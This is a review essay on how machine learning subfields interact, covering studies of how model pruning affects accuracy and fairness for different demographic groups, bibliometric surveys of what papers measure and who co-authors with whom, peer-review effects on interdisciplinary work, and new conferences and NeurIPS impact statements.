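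Hooker and colleagues link the rise in male false positives to the scarcity of blond men in the training data. But these false positives are men without blond hair who were wrongly labeled blond, and men without blond hair make up about 41% of CelebA. Errors on blond men, the rare group, appear in the false negative rate. The unpruned model already missed 63% of blond men, and pruning increased that rate by less than it did for other blond people, in both relative and absolute terms.

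It is also unclear whether pruning made the model less fair between the sexes. The gap in false positive rates narrowed from 3.19 to 3.00 points, and the gap in false negative rates from 43.56 to 41.14. Only the gap in total error widened, from 4.78 to 5.97.

The evidence on age is stronger. All three error rates rose more for people not labelled young, in both relative and absolute terms, and all three gaps widened. The false positive rate rose by 1.14 percentage points for this group and by 0.08 for young people. Most of the rise among men came from older men, whose false positive rate doubled from 1.12% to 2.25%, while the rate for young men barely changed, from 0.81% to 0.86%. The published table has no usable figures for older women because its columns for young and older women repeat those for all young and all older people.

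The study therefore shows that pruning can change error rates more for some groups than for others while overall accuracy falls by little more than one percentage point, but not that pruning generally harms the rarest group most. The group comparisons also come from only one network design and one task, classifying hair colour, where mistakes have few consequences.

The team included researchers from two subcommunities. Hooker had co-written a 2019 comparison of pruning methods, and Emily Denton, another author, had co-written a study of how language models treat mentions of disability. The full experiment needed at least 210 trained networks, but a rough first comparison would have needed only a few, so the computation required does not explain why nobody had made one.

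### Gradients, curvature and the decision boundary

Tran and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation of why pruning costs some groups more than others. They define a group's "excessive loss" as its average loss under the pruned model minus its average loss under the full model:

R(a) = J(θ̄; Dₐ) − J(θ*; Dₐ).

Here θ* is the full set of weights, θ̄ is the same set with the pruned weights at zero, and Dₐ is the data for group a. The unfairness of pruning is the largest difference in excessive loss between any two groups. If d is the length of the change in the weights, then

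R(a) ≤ ‖gₐ‖·d + ½·λₐ·d² + terms of order d³.

The first quantity, ‖gₐ‖, is the length of the group's gradient at the end of training. The model's overall gradient is then close to zero, but the groups' gradients may still point in opposite directions. With 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, the gradients cancel when 900·g_A + 100·g_B = 0, so the smaller group's average gradient is nine times as long. With more than two groups, a smaller group doesn't always have a longer gradient, but Tran and colleagues measured the same tendency in UTKFace, a set of face photographs. They also show that gradients tend to be longer for groups on which the model makes larger errors.

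The second quantity, λₐ, measures how sharply the group's loss curves as the weights change. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a classifier with two classes, this curvature depends partly on f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability of one class. The product is 0.25 when both classes are equally likely (f = 0.5) and about 0.05 when f is 0.95. A group with many photographs close to the decision boundary can therefore have a sharply curved loss, and a small change in the weights can easily change the model's predictions for that group.

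The figures below are invented and leave out the terms of order d³.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 900 | 100 |
| Gradient length | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Curvature λ | 1 | 4 |
| Limit on excessive loss, d = 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.95 |
| Limit on excessive loss, d = 1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Doubling the change in the weights widens the difference between the two limits from about 0.8 to 2.3, so heavier pruning may be less fair. But these are upper limits, and a group's actual loss can be far lower. Removing 90% of a network's weights is also a large change, so the omitted terms may matter. And developers usually continue training during or after pruning, which can adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

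Large gradients are also the likely reason why differentially private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. The shared explanation is probably no coincidence, because Cuong Tran and Ferdinando Fioretto had worked on the fairness of differential privacy before they studied pruning. Tran and colleagues presented their pruning analysis in the main track of NeurIPS 2022, so by then the question had reached a general machine learning conference.

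### Rare classes or difficult ones?

In *Prune Responsibly* (2020), Michela Paganini, who had worked on pruning methods, tested the effect on a much larger scale. Paganini pruned more than 100,000 image classifiers and tracked accuracy for each class, almost a million cases in all. A regression analysis linked the uneven drops in accuracy to class imbalance, where some classes have far fewer examples than others, and to the complexity of the classes. There are only about eight cases per model, so the same few classes recur many times and the evidence is less varied than the total suggests. The classes are also mostly kinds of image rather than groups of people.

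Rarity and difficulty often go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Lin, Kim and Joo (2022) provide a useful test in *FairGRAPE* because one of their datasets, FairFace, has fairly similar numbers of photographs for seven racial groups. They trained networks to predict either race or gender and pruned them in several ways. The table shows accuracy before and after ordinary pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

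| Group | Images | Predicting race | Change | Predicting gender | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,612 | 73.9% → 64.7% | −9.2 | 94.6% → 82.9% | −11.7 |
| Hispanic | 14,990 | 59.6% → 8.6% | −51.0 | 95.9% → 87.2% | −8.7 |
| East Asian | 13,837 | 77.6% → 78.3% | +0.7 | 94.7% → 82.2% | −12.5 |
| Indian | 13,835 | 75.4% → 37.8% | −37.6 | 96.3% → 86.2% | −10.1 |
| Black | 13,789 | 83.2% → 77.9% | −5.3 | 90.5% → 78.9% | −11.6 |
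| Southeast Asian | 12,210 | 66.9% → 31.1% | −35.8 | 94.4% → 82.2% | −12.2 |
| Middle Eastern | 10,425 | 66.2% → 30.0% | −36.2 | 95.6% → 88.3% | −7.3 |

Rarity cannot explain the collapse in accuracy on Hispanic faces, because they were the second-largest group. The full model was least accurate on them, and accuracy on the next two hardest groups also fell by more than 35 points. Difficulty is the better explanation here, although accuracy on Indian faces fell just as much from a much higher starting point.

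Accuracy losses were much more even across groups when the networks predicted gender. No group lost more than 12.5 points, and Middle Eastern faces, the smallest group, lost least. When a network predicts race, the group is also the label being predicted, so a pruned model that almost stops predicting "Hispanic" will get nearly every Hispanic face wrong. That is little evidence of how well the same model would work for Hispanic people in another task. Overall accuracy on race also fell from 72.0% to 47.9%, which an ordinary benchmark would have revealed.

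Tran and colleagues' main illustration has the same limitation, since their network predicts ethnicity and they compare its accuracy across ethnic groups. As pruning increased, accuracy for White faces, 42% of the data, held steady or rose, while accuracy for the "Others" category, 7% of the data, dropped sharply. They describe this as the rich getting richer and the poor getting poorer. But in another of their tests, a small network predicted ethnicity and they compared its accuracy across age groups. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 17.9 points at 30% pruning to 13.4 at 90%.

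### Better pruning adds less bias

Compression specialists soon took up the question. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), who worked on pruning at the research institute IST Austria, returned to CelebA in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*. Dan Alistarh also worked for Neural Magic, a company whose software runs pruned networks efficiently. The authors thanked Hooker for feedback.

Their main measure was "bias amplification". Suppose men make up 60% of the people in the test photographs who have a certain attribute, but 64% of the people the model labels as having it. The bias amplification is 0.04, which suggests that the model is partly using sex to predict the attribute.

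Iofinova and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once. Hooker and colleagues had pruned each layer separately, but Iofinova and colleagues removed the smallest weights across the whole network and trained for longer. Accuracy rose slightly, from 90.4% for the full model to 91.3% at 95% pruning. Bias amplification barely changed until they had removed 90% to 95% of the weights, and then it grew more quickly.

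The heavily pruned models were also less certain. The share of predictions between 0.1 and 0.9 had roughly doubled at 99.5% pruning. For each attribute, the models gave the less common answer too rarely. The full models gave it 90% as often as they should have, and the most heavily pruned ones 81%. This shift towards common answers could also help explain the results on race and ethnicity.

An unpruned model trained to predict a single attribute amplified bias about as much as a 40-attribute model with 99.5% of its weights removed. Pruning the single-attribute models made little further difference. Hooker and colleagues had also trained their networks on a single attribute, blond hair, but their result does not directly conflict with this one because the measures differ. Bias amplification depends on how many people from each group receive a label. If a model makes equal numbers of extra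 false positives and false negatives among older people, their error rate rises but bias amplification stays the same.

Experiments on two other network designs gave similar results, although the lightweight MobileNet deteriorated at lower levels of pruning. Together, these results are evidence that pruning does not necessarily increase bias. Much of the harm in earlier studies may have come from cruder pruning or shorter training, and developers can avoid some of it without losing accuracy.

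### Pruning with fairness as a goal

By 2022 researchers had begun to build fairness into pruning. Lin and colleagues' method, FairGRAPE, first estimates each weight's importance to each group. The score for a weight w is (g·w)², where g is the gradient of the group's loss with respect to that weight. This approximates the square of the change in the group's loss from setting the weight to zero. FairGRAPE then chooses which weights to keep, one at a time. At each step it finds the group whose share of total importance is furthest below its share in the original network, and keeps the weight that matters most to that group.

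On FairFace's race task, FairGRAPE kept 65.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the best of four standard methods. The standard deviation of the changes in accuracy across racial groups was 6.1 points, compared with 10.7. The benefit was much smaller on the gender task, where the standard deviation was 0.77 points, compared with 0.93. The paper claims a reduction in disparity of up to 90%. One reduction of about that size was in an already very small gap between men and women on the gender task, which fell from 0.47 points to 0.05.

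Tran and colleagues proposed training the model so that each group's loss stays close to the overall loss. This also tends to even out the groups' gradients and their distances from the decision boundary. The table shows results for a small network that predicted ethnicity, with age bands as the groups. "Fair" means the researchers applied the constraint after pruning, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the most and least accurate groups.

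| Weights removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, ordinary pruning | 17.9 | 18.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Gap, fair | 17.2 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 5.0 |
| Accuracy, ordinary pruning | 54.6% | 54.5% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Accuracy, fair | 53.8% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 47.2% |

The constraint greatly reduced the gap only at 90% pruning, where it also lowered accuracy by almost nine points. At 70%, it widened the gap and lowered accuracy. Results were better for larger networks, where the constraint produced smaller gaps than ordinary pruning and similar accuracy.

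Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization* that making a model fair before or after pruning is unreliable, because the choice of weights to keep and the values of those weights depend on each other. Their method alternates between adjusting the weights and revising the choice of which to keep, both under the same fairness constraint. In their tests, it matched the strongest competing methods on accuracy and fairness with over 94% fewer training steps.

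Dai and colleagues also separate two goals that earlier discussions often mixed: a small gap in accuracy between groups after pruning, and a similar *loss* of accuracy for each group. In Hooker and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the sexes after pruning was 5.97 points, of which pruning had added only 1.19. A developer who aimed only for equal losses would have kept the original 4.78-point gap.

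*Prune Responsibly* proposes changing both how developers prune models and how they choose among the pruned models. Developers would compare candidates on size, accuracy and fairness, and discard any model if another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. They would then have to judge how much accuracy or fairness to give up for a smaller model.

The three training methods need a record of each person's group, but Iofinova and colleagues tested two remedies that do not. The first adjusts the score at which a model answers "yes", so that it gives each answer about as often as it should. This almost eliminated bias amplification in models with up to 90% of their weights removed.

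The second remedy replaces the pruned model's answers with correct labels on the images about which the full model was least certain. In the model with 99.5% of its weights removed, supplying labels for the most uncertain 5% of images reduced average bias amplification by 23%, and supplying them for 10% reduced it by 35%. But the developer has to prepare the labels in advance and ship them with the model, so this remedy cannot correct answers about people whose images were not labeled beforehand.

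## Counting what papers measure and who works together, 2021 to 2026

The pruning studies document one gap in detail, but they cannot show how common such gaps are. Starting in 2021, some groups of researchers classified what papers measured, and others mapped who wrote papers with whom.

### One subject at a time at ACL 2021

Ruder and colleagues classified the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021, a leading conference on language processing. They recorded whether each paper contributed to multilinguality (work on several languages), fairness and bias, efficiency, or interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its answers).

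| Subject | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Multilinguality | 13.9% |
| Fairness and bias | 6.3% |
| Efficiency | 17.8% |
| Interpretability | 11.7% |
| None of the four | 56.6% |
| Two or more | 6.1% |

Combined papers were bound to be scarce because each subject is fairly rare. If papers covered the four subjects independently, about 7.6% would cover two or more, which is not far above the actual figure. The particular combinations differ much more from what chance would produce. Ruder and colleagues count 26 combined papers, although 6.1% would be 28. The 26 divide as follows.

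| Combination | Papers expected by chance | Papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and multilinguality | 11 | 17 |
| Efficiency with fairness or interpretability, but not multilinguality | 12 | 5 |
| Two or more subjects, not including efficiency | 11 | 4 |

Researchers therefore combined efficiency with multilinguality more often than expected by chance, but seldom combined fairness or interpretability with anything else. The four papers in the last row, under 1% of the total, were the only ones to combine any of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability. Some shortfall would probably appear even in a field without divisions, since a conference paper has room for only a few experiments. The one paper that covered three subjects found that methods for speeding up translation had little effect on overall quality but greatly increased gender bias.

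Ruder and colleagues partly blame conference tracks. Each submission goes to one track, whose reviewers may not appreciate a contribution to another subject. ACL 2021 had no efficiency track, although three related conferences that year did, so papers on efficiency had to go to tracks on other subjects. This might help explain why efficiency appeared in so many combinations. Tracks cannot be the whole explanation, because multilinguality had its own track and also appeared in most of the combined papers.

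Ruder and colleagues also looked at BlackboxNLP 2021, a workshop on interpretability, where a second subject might have helped a paper stand out. Only one of the first ten available papers had a second subject. They compare this with the 6.1% at ACL, but every workshop paper already covered one of the four subjects. A fairer comparison is with the ACL papers that covered at least one subject, 14% of which covered another. Because the sample is only ten papers, the true share at the workshop could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

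The habit of testing one thing may start in the classroom. Ruder and colleagues asked teachers about the first experiment in their introductory language processing courses and received 71 replies. More than three quarters used English data, and more than three quarters asked students to optimise accuracy or F1, a similar measure.

### What evaluations leave out

Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers and recorded how they tested their models. The table covers the 195 papers that included a test. A paper could use both kinds of test data.

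| Practice | Language (97 papers) | Vision (98 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Test data from the same distribution as the training data | 78 | 97 |
| Test data from a different distribution | 28 | 25 |
| Reports statistical significance | 24 | 7 |
| Reports error bars or a similar range | 10 | 16 |

Only 13% of the papers reported error bars, which are especially important for small groups. Papers rarely broke their results down by type of input, and Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses. Their published table has no category for fairness, so they seem to have noticed this as they read.

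Finding none is compatible with the 6.3% at ACL 2021, because only 20 of the 200 papers came from that conference and 6.3% of 20 is about one. The two studies also counted different things. Ruder and colleagues looked for papers that contributed to fairness, while Hutchinson and colleagues looked at how papers of every kind evaluated their models. The second count is more relevant to interactions, because a new compression method can affect fairness even if its inventors have no interest in the subject.

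Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluating a learning method from evaluating an application, and they do not attribute the omission to carelessness. A researcher who wants to know which of two methods learns better can reasonably compare their accuracy on data like the training data. A hospital that wants to use the resulting model needs to know which patients it fails on and what happens when the patients change. Problems arise when someone uses an evaluation of the method to answer questions about the application.

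### Many papers, few datasets

The choice of dataset also limits what researchers can measure. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used a public catalogue of papers to study 133 tasks, such as face recognition and image generation. For each task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use, then

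G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄),

which they multiply by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. Suppose a task has four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each. The differences add up to 360 and the average use is 25, so G = 360 ÷ 800 = 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60. That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller for language tasks, and some versions of the analysis found none.

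Researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks. In the median vision task, about 72% of papers used a borrowed dataset, compared with 27% in the median language task. Only 7.5% of image-generation papers tested their models on datasets made for that purpose. Shared data therefore connects communities that work on different tasks, even when they report different measures.

A popular dataset makes some questions about interactions easier to answer than others. Several of the pruning studies relied on CelebA's labels for sex and age. If a dataset has no such labels, researchers have to add them before they can compare groups. Concentration could also help, because adding group labels to one widely used dataset would let hundreds of teams report errors by group on the same images.

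But the popular datasets may be poorly suited to this purpose. Koch and colleagues found that face recognition researchers relied on eight main datasets, many with significant racial and gender biases, and two of the eight have since been withdrawn. They also accept that there are good reasons to concentrate on a few datasets. Researchers need to reuse a benchmark to learn whether it measures anything useful, and few institutions can afford to collect very large datasets or have access to data such as medical records.

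### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied researchers rather than experiments. They use "safety" to mean technical work on making advanced AI reliable and controllable, and "ethics" to mean work on fairness, accountability and harm to society. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then labelled each paper and author by the keywords in the papers.

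| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Next, Roytburg and Miller drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of the links join two authors from the same camp. This share measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves.

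That figure needs a comparison because, with two camps of roughly equal size, about half of the links would stay within a camp even if people chose co-authors at random. Roytburg and Miller used two null models, which are artificial networks without the pattern under study. One keeps every link and shuffles the labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's label and number of links but changes who is linked to whom. They generated 1,000 versions of each, and the real network's homophily was significantly higher than in either.

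The published labels do not quite fit this result, in which 16.9% of links cross between the camps. A safety-only author and an ethics-only author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would make at least one of them a mixed author. The calculation must therefore have placed at least some mixed authors in one camp or the other, and many of the links within a camp may join people who publish on both subjects.

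Co-authors also tend to get similar labels because their joint papers count toward both labels. If two people wrote two joint papers and nothing else in the collection, their labels are always identical. Both null models remove this connection, so the real network would look divided by comparison even if people chose co-authors without regard to subject. A better test would label each author in a pair using only papers written without the other. Some division between the camps is still likely, but the 83.1% figure is probably too high.

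Other results in the study suggest a weaker division. The table shows how many pairs of authors are within five links of each other.

| Pair of authors | Connected |
|---|---|
| Both in safety | 23.6% |
| Both in ethics | 15.0% |
| One in each | 16.9% |

If the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, 21.5% of mixed pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher) would be connected. The actual share is lower, so the two camps are further apart than chance predicts. But two ethics researchers are less likely to be connected than a mixed pair. When chains of up to seven links are counted, the connection rate for mixed pairs and the average rate for pairs within a camp differ by only one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

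Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the network's overall structure, in which a few prolific authors connect many of the others.

Co-authorship is good evidence that people have worked together, but people can also learn from papers by strangers. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their study measures social separation and may miss an exchange of ideas. A joint paper is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing a gap, since a pruning specialist can run a fairness test alone, and two people from different fields can write a paper that measures nothing. The keyword lists don't include compression or optimizers, so the map cannot show most of the interactions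 between those fields and others.

### Bridging problems instead of communities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, propose a way to connect safety and ethics without first merging the two communities. They describe four ways in which the camps deal with each other:

- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** people avoid discussing their differences.
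- **Compartmentalized coexistence:** the camps share conferences but follow separate agendas.
- **Critical bridging:** people state their disagreements openly and look for work they can do together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that coexistence, though it looks the most harmless, lets questions between the camps go unanswered and leads one side to reinvent the other's ideas. They recommend critical bridging focused on shared problems. People who disagree about which risks matter most could then still work on the same experiment.

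Researchers compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers to find shared problems. Both sets covered interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of where data came from, malicious use, and shifts between training data and real conditions, but they often studied different aspects of these problems. For example, safety papers mostly examined whether a model still performs well after a data shift, while ethics papers often examined whether it is still fair. One experiment could measure both performance and fairness on the same model.

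The language of the two sets also grew more similar, mainly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making scientific prose more uniform. Their topic classification relies on one person's reading of titles and abstracts, so it may miss experiments described only in the main text.

The proposal suits interactions well because most of the earlier cases needed one team and one well-chosen experiment, not agreement between whole fields. But a list of shared topics does not identify which experiments are missing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect work on shared problems to bring the communities together eventually, though they have not tested this.

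### Do reviewers mark down work that crosses fields?

Many researchers believe that reviewers penalize interdisciplinary work. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey of software engineering researchers, participants said that reviewers had called their interdisciplinary work out of scope or lacked the expertise to judge it. They advised others to write narrowly focused papers and to choose a lead author from the venue's field. These accounts explain how a penalty could arise but not how often it does, because researchers in any field may blame reviewers when their papers are rejected.

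For a long time there was little quantitative evidence of a penalty for interdisciplinary work, as *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) noted. Most studies examined only published papers. If reviewers had rejected all but the best interdisciplinary papers, the published ones would look strong and hide the bias.

Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, avoided this problem by using records of 128,950 submissions, including rejected ones, to 62 science and technology journals from one physics publisher. They measured how many disciplines each paper's title and abstract covered and, separately, how many its references covered. The table shows the change in percentage points for a paper one standard deviation more interdisciplinary than another.

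| More interdisciplinary in | Positive reviews | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| References | +0.7 | +0.9 |

Papers on broad topics did no worse than others if their references were broad too, and journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary had no penalty of either kind. Reviewers may distrust authors who enter a second field without knowing its literature, or those authors' papers may really be weaker. Xiang and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because they observed decisions without controlling who wrote what.

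These effects are small and may not apply to machine learning, because the study compared whole disciplines, whereas pruning and fairness both belong largely to computer science. Funders may be harsher than journals on interdisciplinary work, since some studies have found that interdisciplinary grant proposals succeed less often.

The closest evidence from machine learning is about differences between topics. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 50,289 submissions from 2021 to 2026 to ICLR, another leading conference. Among papers with an average score of about 5.0, the acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful.

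That comparison exaggerates the usual difference because it uses the extremes of 55 topics and combines six years of data. The score a paper needed for acceptance fell between 2024 and 2026, so topics that became popular late would look favoured even if the conference treated all topics alike. In 2026 alone, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics at the same score was 6.2 percentage points. That is still large enough to matter to an author, although papers with equal scores may not be equally good.

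Binyan Xu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that reviewers of different topics score differently and that chairs use information beyond the scores. Their study does not identify papers that cross fields, but it suggests that the decision on a paper about the fairness of pruned models could depend on whether the organisers classify it under pruning or fairness.

The claim that machine learning reviewers punish papers for including work such as a fairness experiment is plausible but unproven, since nobody seems to have published a direct test. Researchers could send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with an added fairness experiment, and compare the scores.

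### The case for specialization

Narrow goals and shared benchmarks have also helped the field make rapid progress. Koch and Peterson (2024) trace this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using interviews, archives and publication data. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers had many rival theories and no agreed way to choose between them. After disappointing results led to funding cuts, US government funders introduced benchmarks to see what their money was buying.

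Benchmarks gave researchers with different theories a common test. Newcomers could join without first taking sides in old disputes, and anyone could check a claim quickly. Koch and Peterson conclude that AI's most dramatic progress came after the field adopted benchmarks, and largely because of them. Their evidence is historical, so it cannot separate the effect of benchmarks from that of faster computers and larger datasets, which they also consider essential.

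Koch and Peterson also describe drawbacks. If researchers can win recognition only by improving accuracy, the safest project is a small improvement to a proven method. They argue that the field neglected explanation and efficiency as a result and came to depend on ever-larger models. They call the outcome a "monoculture", after growing a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces diversity. In their view, nobody can say whether such a system is better or worse for knowledge overall.

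Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most complaints about benchmarks but argues that benchmarks worked better than anyone had reason to expect. Accuracy varies widely between datasets, but the ranking of models often stays the same. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 mostly do better on ImageNet too. Researchers used noisy web data to build a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size, and the main ImageNet-era designs ranked in the same order. A specialist who compares methods on one dataset can therefore learn something that holds well beyond it.

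This is strong support for testing accuracy on a few shared datasets, but it does not extend to other properties. Ma and colleagues compared optimizers that had similar accuracy on clean images but differed by up to 18 percentage points in robustness. Even if a ranking by accuracy holds on a hundred datasets, it may not reveal such a difference.

Hardt also points out that language model benchmarks often merge many tasks into a single ranking, and that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to irrelevant changes. For example, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones. Merging accuracy, fairness and privacy into one number would probably cause the same problem, so researchers who measure several properties should report them separately.

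Specialists can also defend the standard experiment as a way to hold everything else constant. Ruder and colleagues reply that a technique may help under standard conditions but do harm under others, so repeating the standard experiment cannot show where a result stops holding.

Another defence is that compression researchers can find the most accurate small models and fairness researchers can audit them later. This works if someone carries out the audit and the developer can still act on the results. But auditors at the end can only accept or reject the chosen model. Researchers may have abandoned a slightly less accurate but much fairer method years earlier.

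The most practical objection to testing every combination is the time it would take. Suppose there are 30 methods and 10 properties. Testing all 300 pairs at five working days each would take 1,500 working days. If one pair in 20 has an effect that matters, each useful discovery would take 100 days of work. Testing the methods two at a time would raise the number of combinations to 4,350, and new methods appear every year.

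One in 20 could be too low or too high. Meng and colleagues found significant side effects in 77% of their comparisons of language model defences, but those defences were meant to change behaviour closely related to the other risks. Iofinova and colleagues saw little change in bias until they had removed about 90% of a network's weights. Researchers mostly test pairs that they expect to interact, and surprising effects are easier to publish, so the literature probably makes interactions look more common than they are.

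A random sample of untested pairs would give a better estimate. Similarly, Ruder and colleagues recommend that researchers who cannot test an individual technique under all relevant conditions choose some of those conditions at random instead of always using the standard experiment.

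## Venues, review rules and grants meant to join fields, 2018 to 2026

A researcher who tests a pruned model for fairness has less time to develop a better pruning method. Conference organisers can encourage such tests by publishing them or asking for them in review, funders can pay for them, and legislators can require them. All three groups have taken steps in this direction since 2018. Researchers have measured the effects of some review rules, but there is much less evidence about the effects of the conferences and grants.

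### Four new conferences

| Conference | First held | What the organisers wanted to join |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) | New York, February 2018 | computer science, statistics, social science and law |
| AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) | New Orleans, February 2018 | AI with philosophy, economics, law, psychology and other disciplines |
| SaTML (Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning) | Raleigh, February 2023 | research on attacks, privacy, fairness and interpretability |
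| IASEAI (International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) | Paris, February 2025 | AI safety and AI ethics |

FAccT, originally called FAT\*, grew out of several workshops, one of which had run for over four years. In a press release before the first conference, ACM FAccT expected over 450 people and announced 17 peer-reviewed papers. One award went to a technical paper on how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair, and another to a study of risk prediction for a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania. Sorelle Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee, hoped to see more work like the hotline study, which combined statistics with social context.

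Two computing societies, AAAI and ACM, founded the AIES conference. In its founding statement, AIES argued that only a multidisciplinary effort could deal with problems such as bias and job losses. A retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), reports that the event sold out with more than 300 registrations and calls it a "resounding success" by attendance. The turnout is good evidence of interest, but it does not show whether the economists and programmers who attended went on to work together.

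SaTML deals more directly with how defences interact, because it joins fields within machine learning. Its call for papers (Papernot, 2022, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*) set the goal of a "unified, coherent scientific community". The first programme, listed in dblp's *SaTML 2023*, included a paper by Julien Ferry and colleagues on using a model's fairness to reconstruct people's sensitive attributes. Researchers at separate fairness and privacy venues could easily miss this kind of side effect. SaTML is still small for a machine learning conference. The second had 34 papers, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* (2024). The fourth took place in Munich in March 2026.

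IASEAI held its first conference in 2025 at OECD headquarters. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026). In July 2026, the association published Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study in its proceedings. The study's data end in 2025, too early to show whether IASEAI has brought safety and ethics researchers closer together.

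### Does a new conference join fields or add another?

A new conference soon acquires its own reviewers, favourite datasets and vocabulary, and can become one more subcommunity. FAccT is the best place to check whether this happens, because *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the 224 papers and abstracts from the conference's first four years by topic, allowing more than one topic per paper.

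| Topic | Share of FAccT papers, 2018 to 2021 |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% |
| Transparency | 26% |
| Accountability | 26% |
| Long-term impact | 17% |
| Other topics, such as privacy | 31% |

About 61% of the conference's papers were broadly scientific or technical, and 30% came from the humanities, social sciences or arts. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 18.7% used the Adult census records and 17.3% used COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores. When Laufer and colleagues grouped papers by who cited whom, privacy and security formed a separate cluster from fairness in machine learning. Clustering algorithms usually find some clusters, however, so the separation may be mild.

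Other evidence is more favourable. Papers on law, social science and ethics became more common over the four years. Laufer and colleagues also surveyed FAccT's authors, reviewers and organisers. On average, respondents rated how far the conference had exposed them to ideas from other disciplines at 3.95 out of 5. They rated the effect of mixed reviewers on the quality of peer review lower, at 3.11, which is indistinguishable from the midpoint of the scale with only 55 answers. Only 60 of the 918 people invited took part, and those who had gained little from FAccT may have been less likely to reply.

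Survey respondents often suggested separating tracks and reviewers by expertise. This would probably improve the reviews, since a lawyer cannot easily check a proof, but it would also restore some of the division that the conference was founded to overcome. Some respondents complained that people doing interdisciplinary work read a handful of papers from another field and then thought they could contribute to it.

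FAccT therefore seems to have become a community with its own habits, while still exposing its members to other disciplines. It has also published research on the gaps themselves, including Hutchinson and colleagues' survey of evaluation practices. But several of the earlier discoveries did not need a joint venue. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's study of private training and Tran and colleagues' study of pruning appeared at NeurIPS, and Song and colleagues presented their work on robust training and privacy at a security conference four years before SaTML began.

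### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Changing the rules of a large existing conference reaches people who would never attend a new one. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms and benefits. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that their average length was 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

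NeurIPS let researchers whose work was very theoretical or general declare that the requirement did not apply to them. Ashurst and colleagues treated every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They counted 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out. Because 74 statements were ambiguous, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from 7% to 11%. The share varied between subjects by much more than this uncertainty.

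| Main subject | Papers | Opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% |
| Applications | 283 | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% |

Papers on subjects that involve people were the most likely to include a statement. Almost a quarter of optimization papers had none, although the choice of optimizer can affect both robustness and group fairness. Many of those papers were probably mathematical and had no trained model to test. But generality is a poor reason to exempt a method, since a general method can end up in many products.

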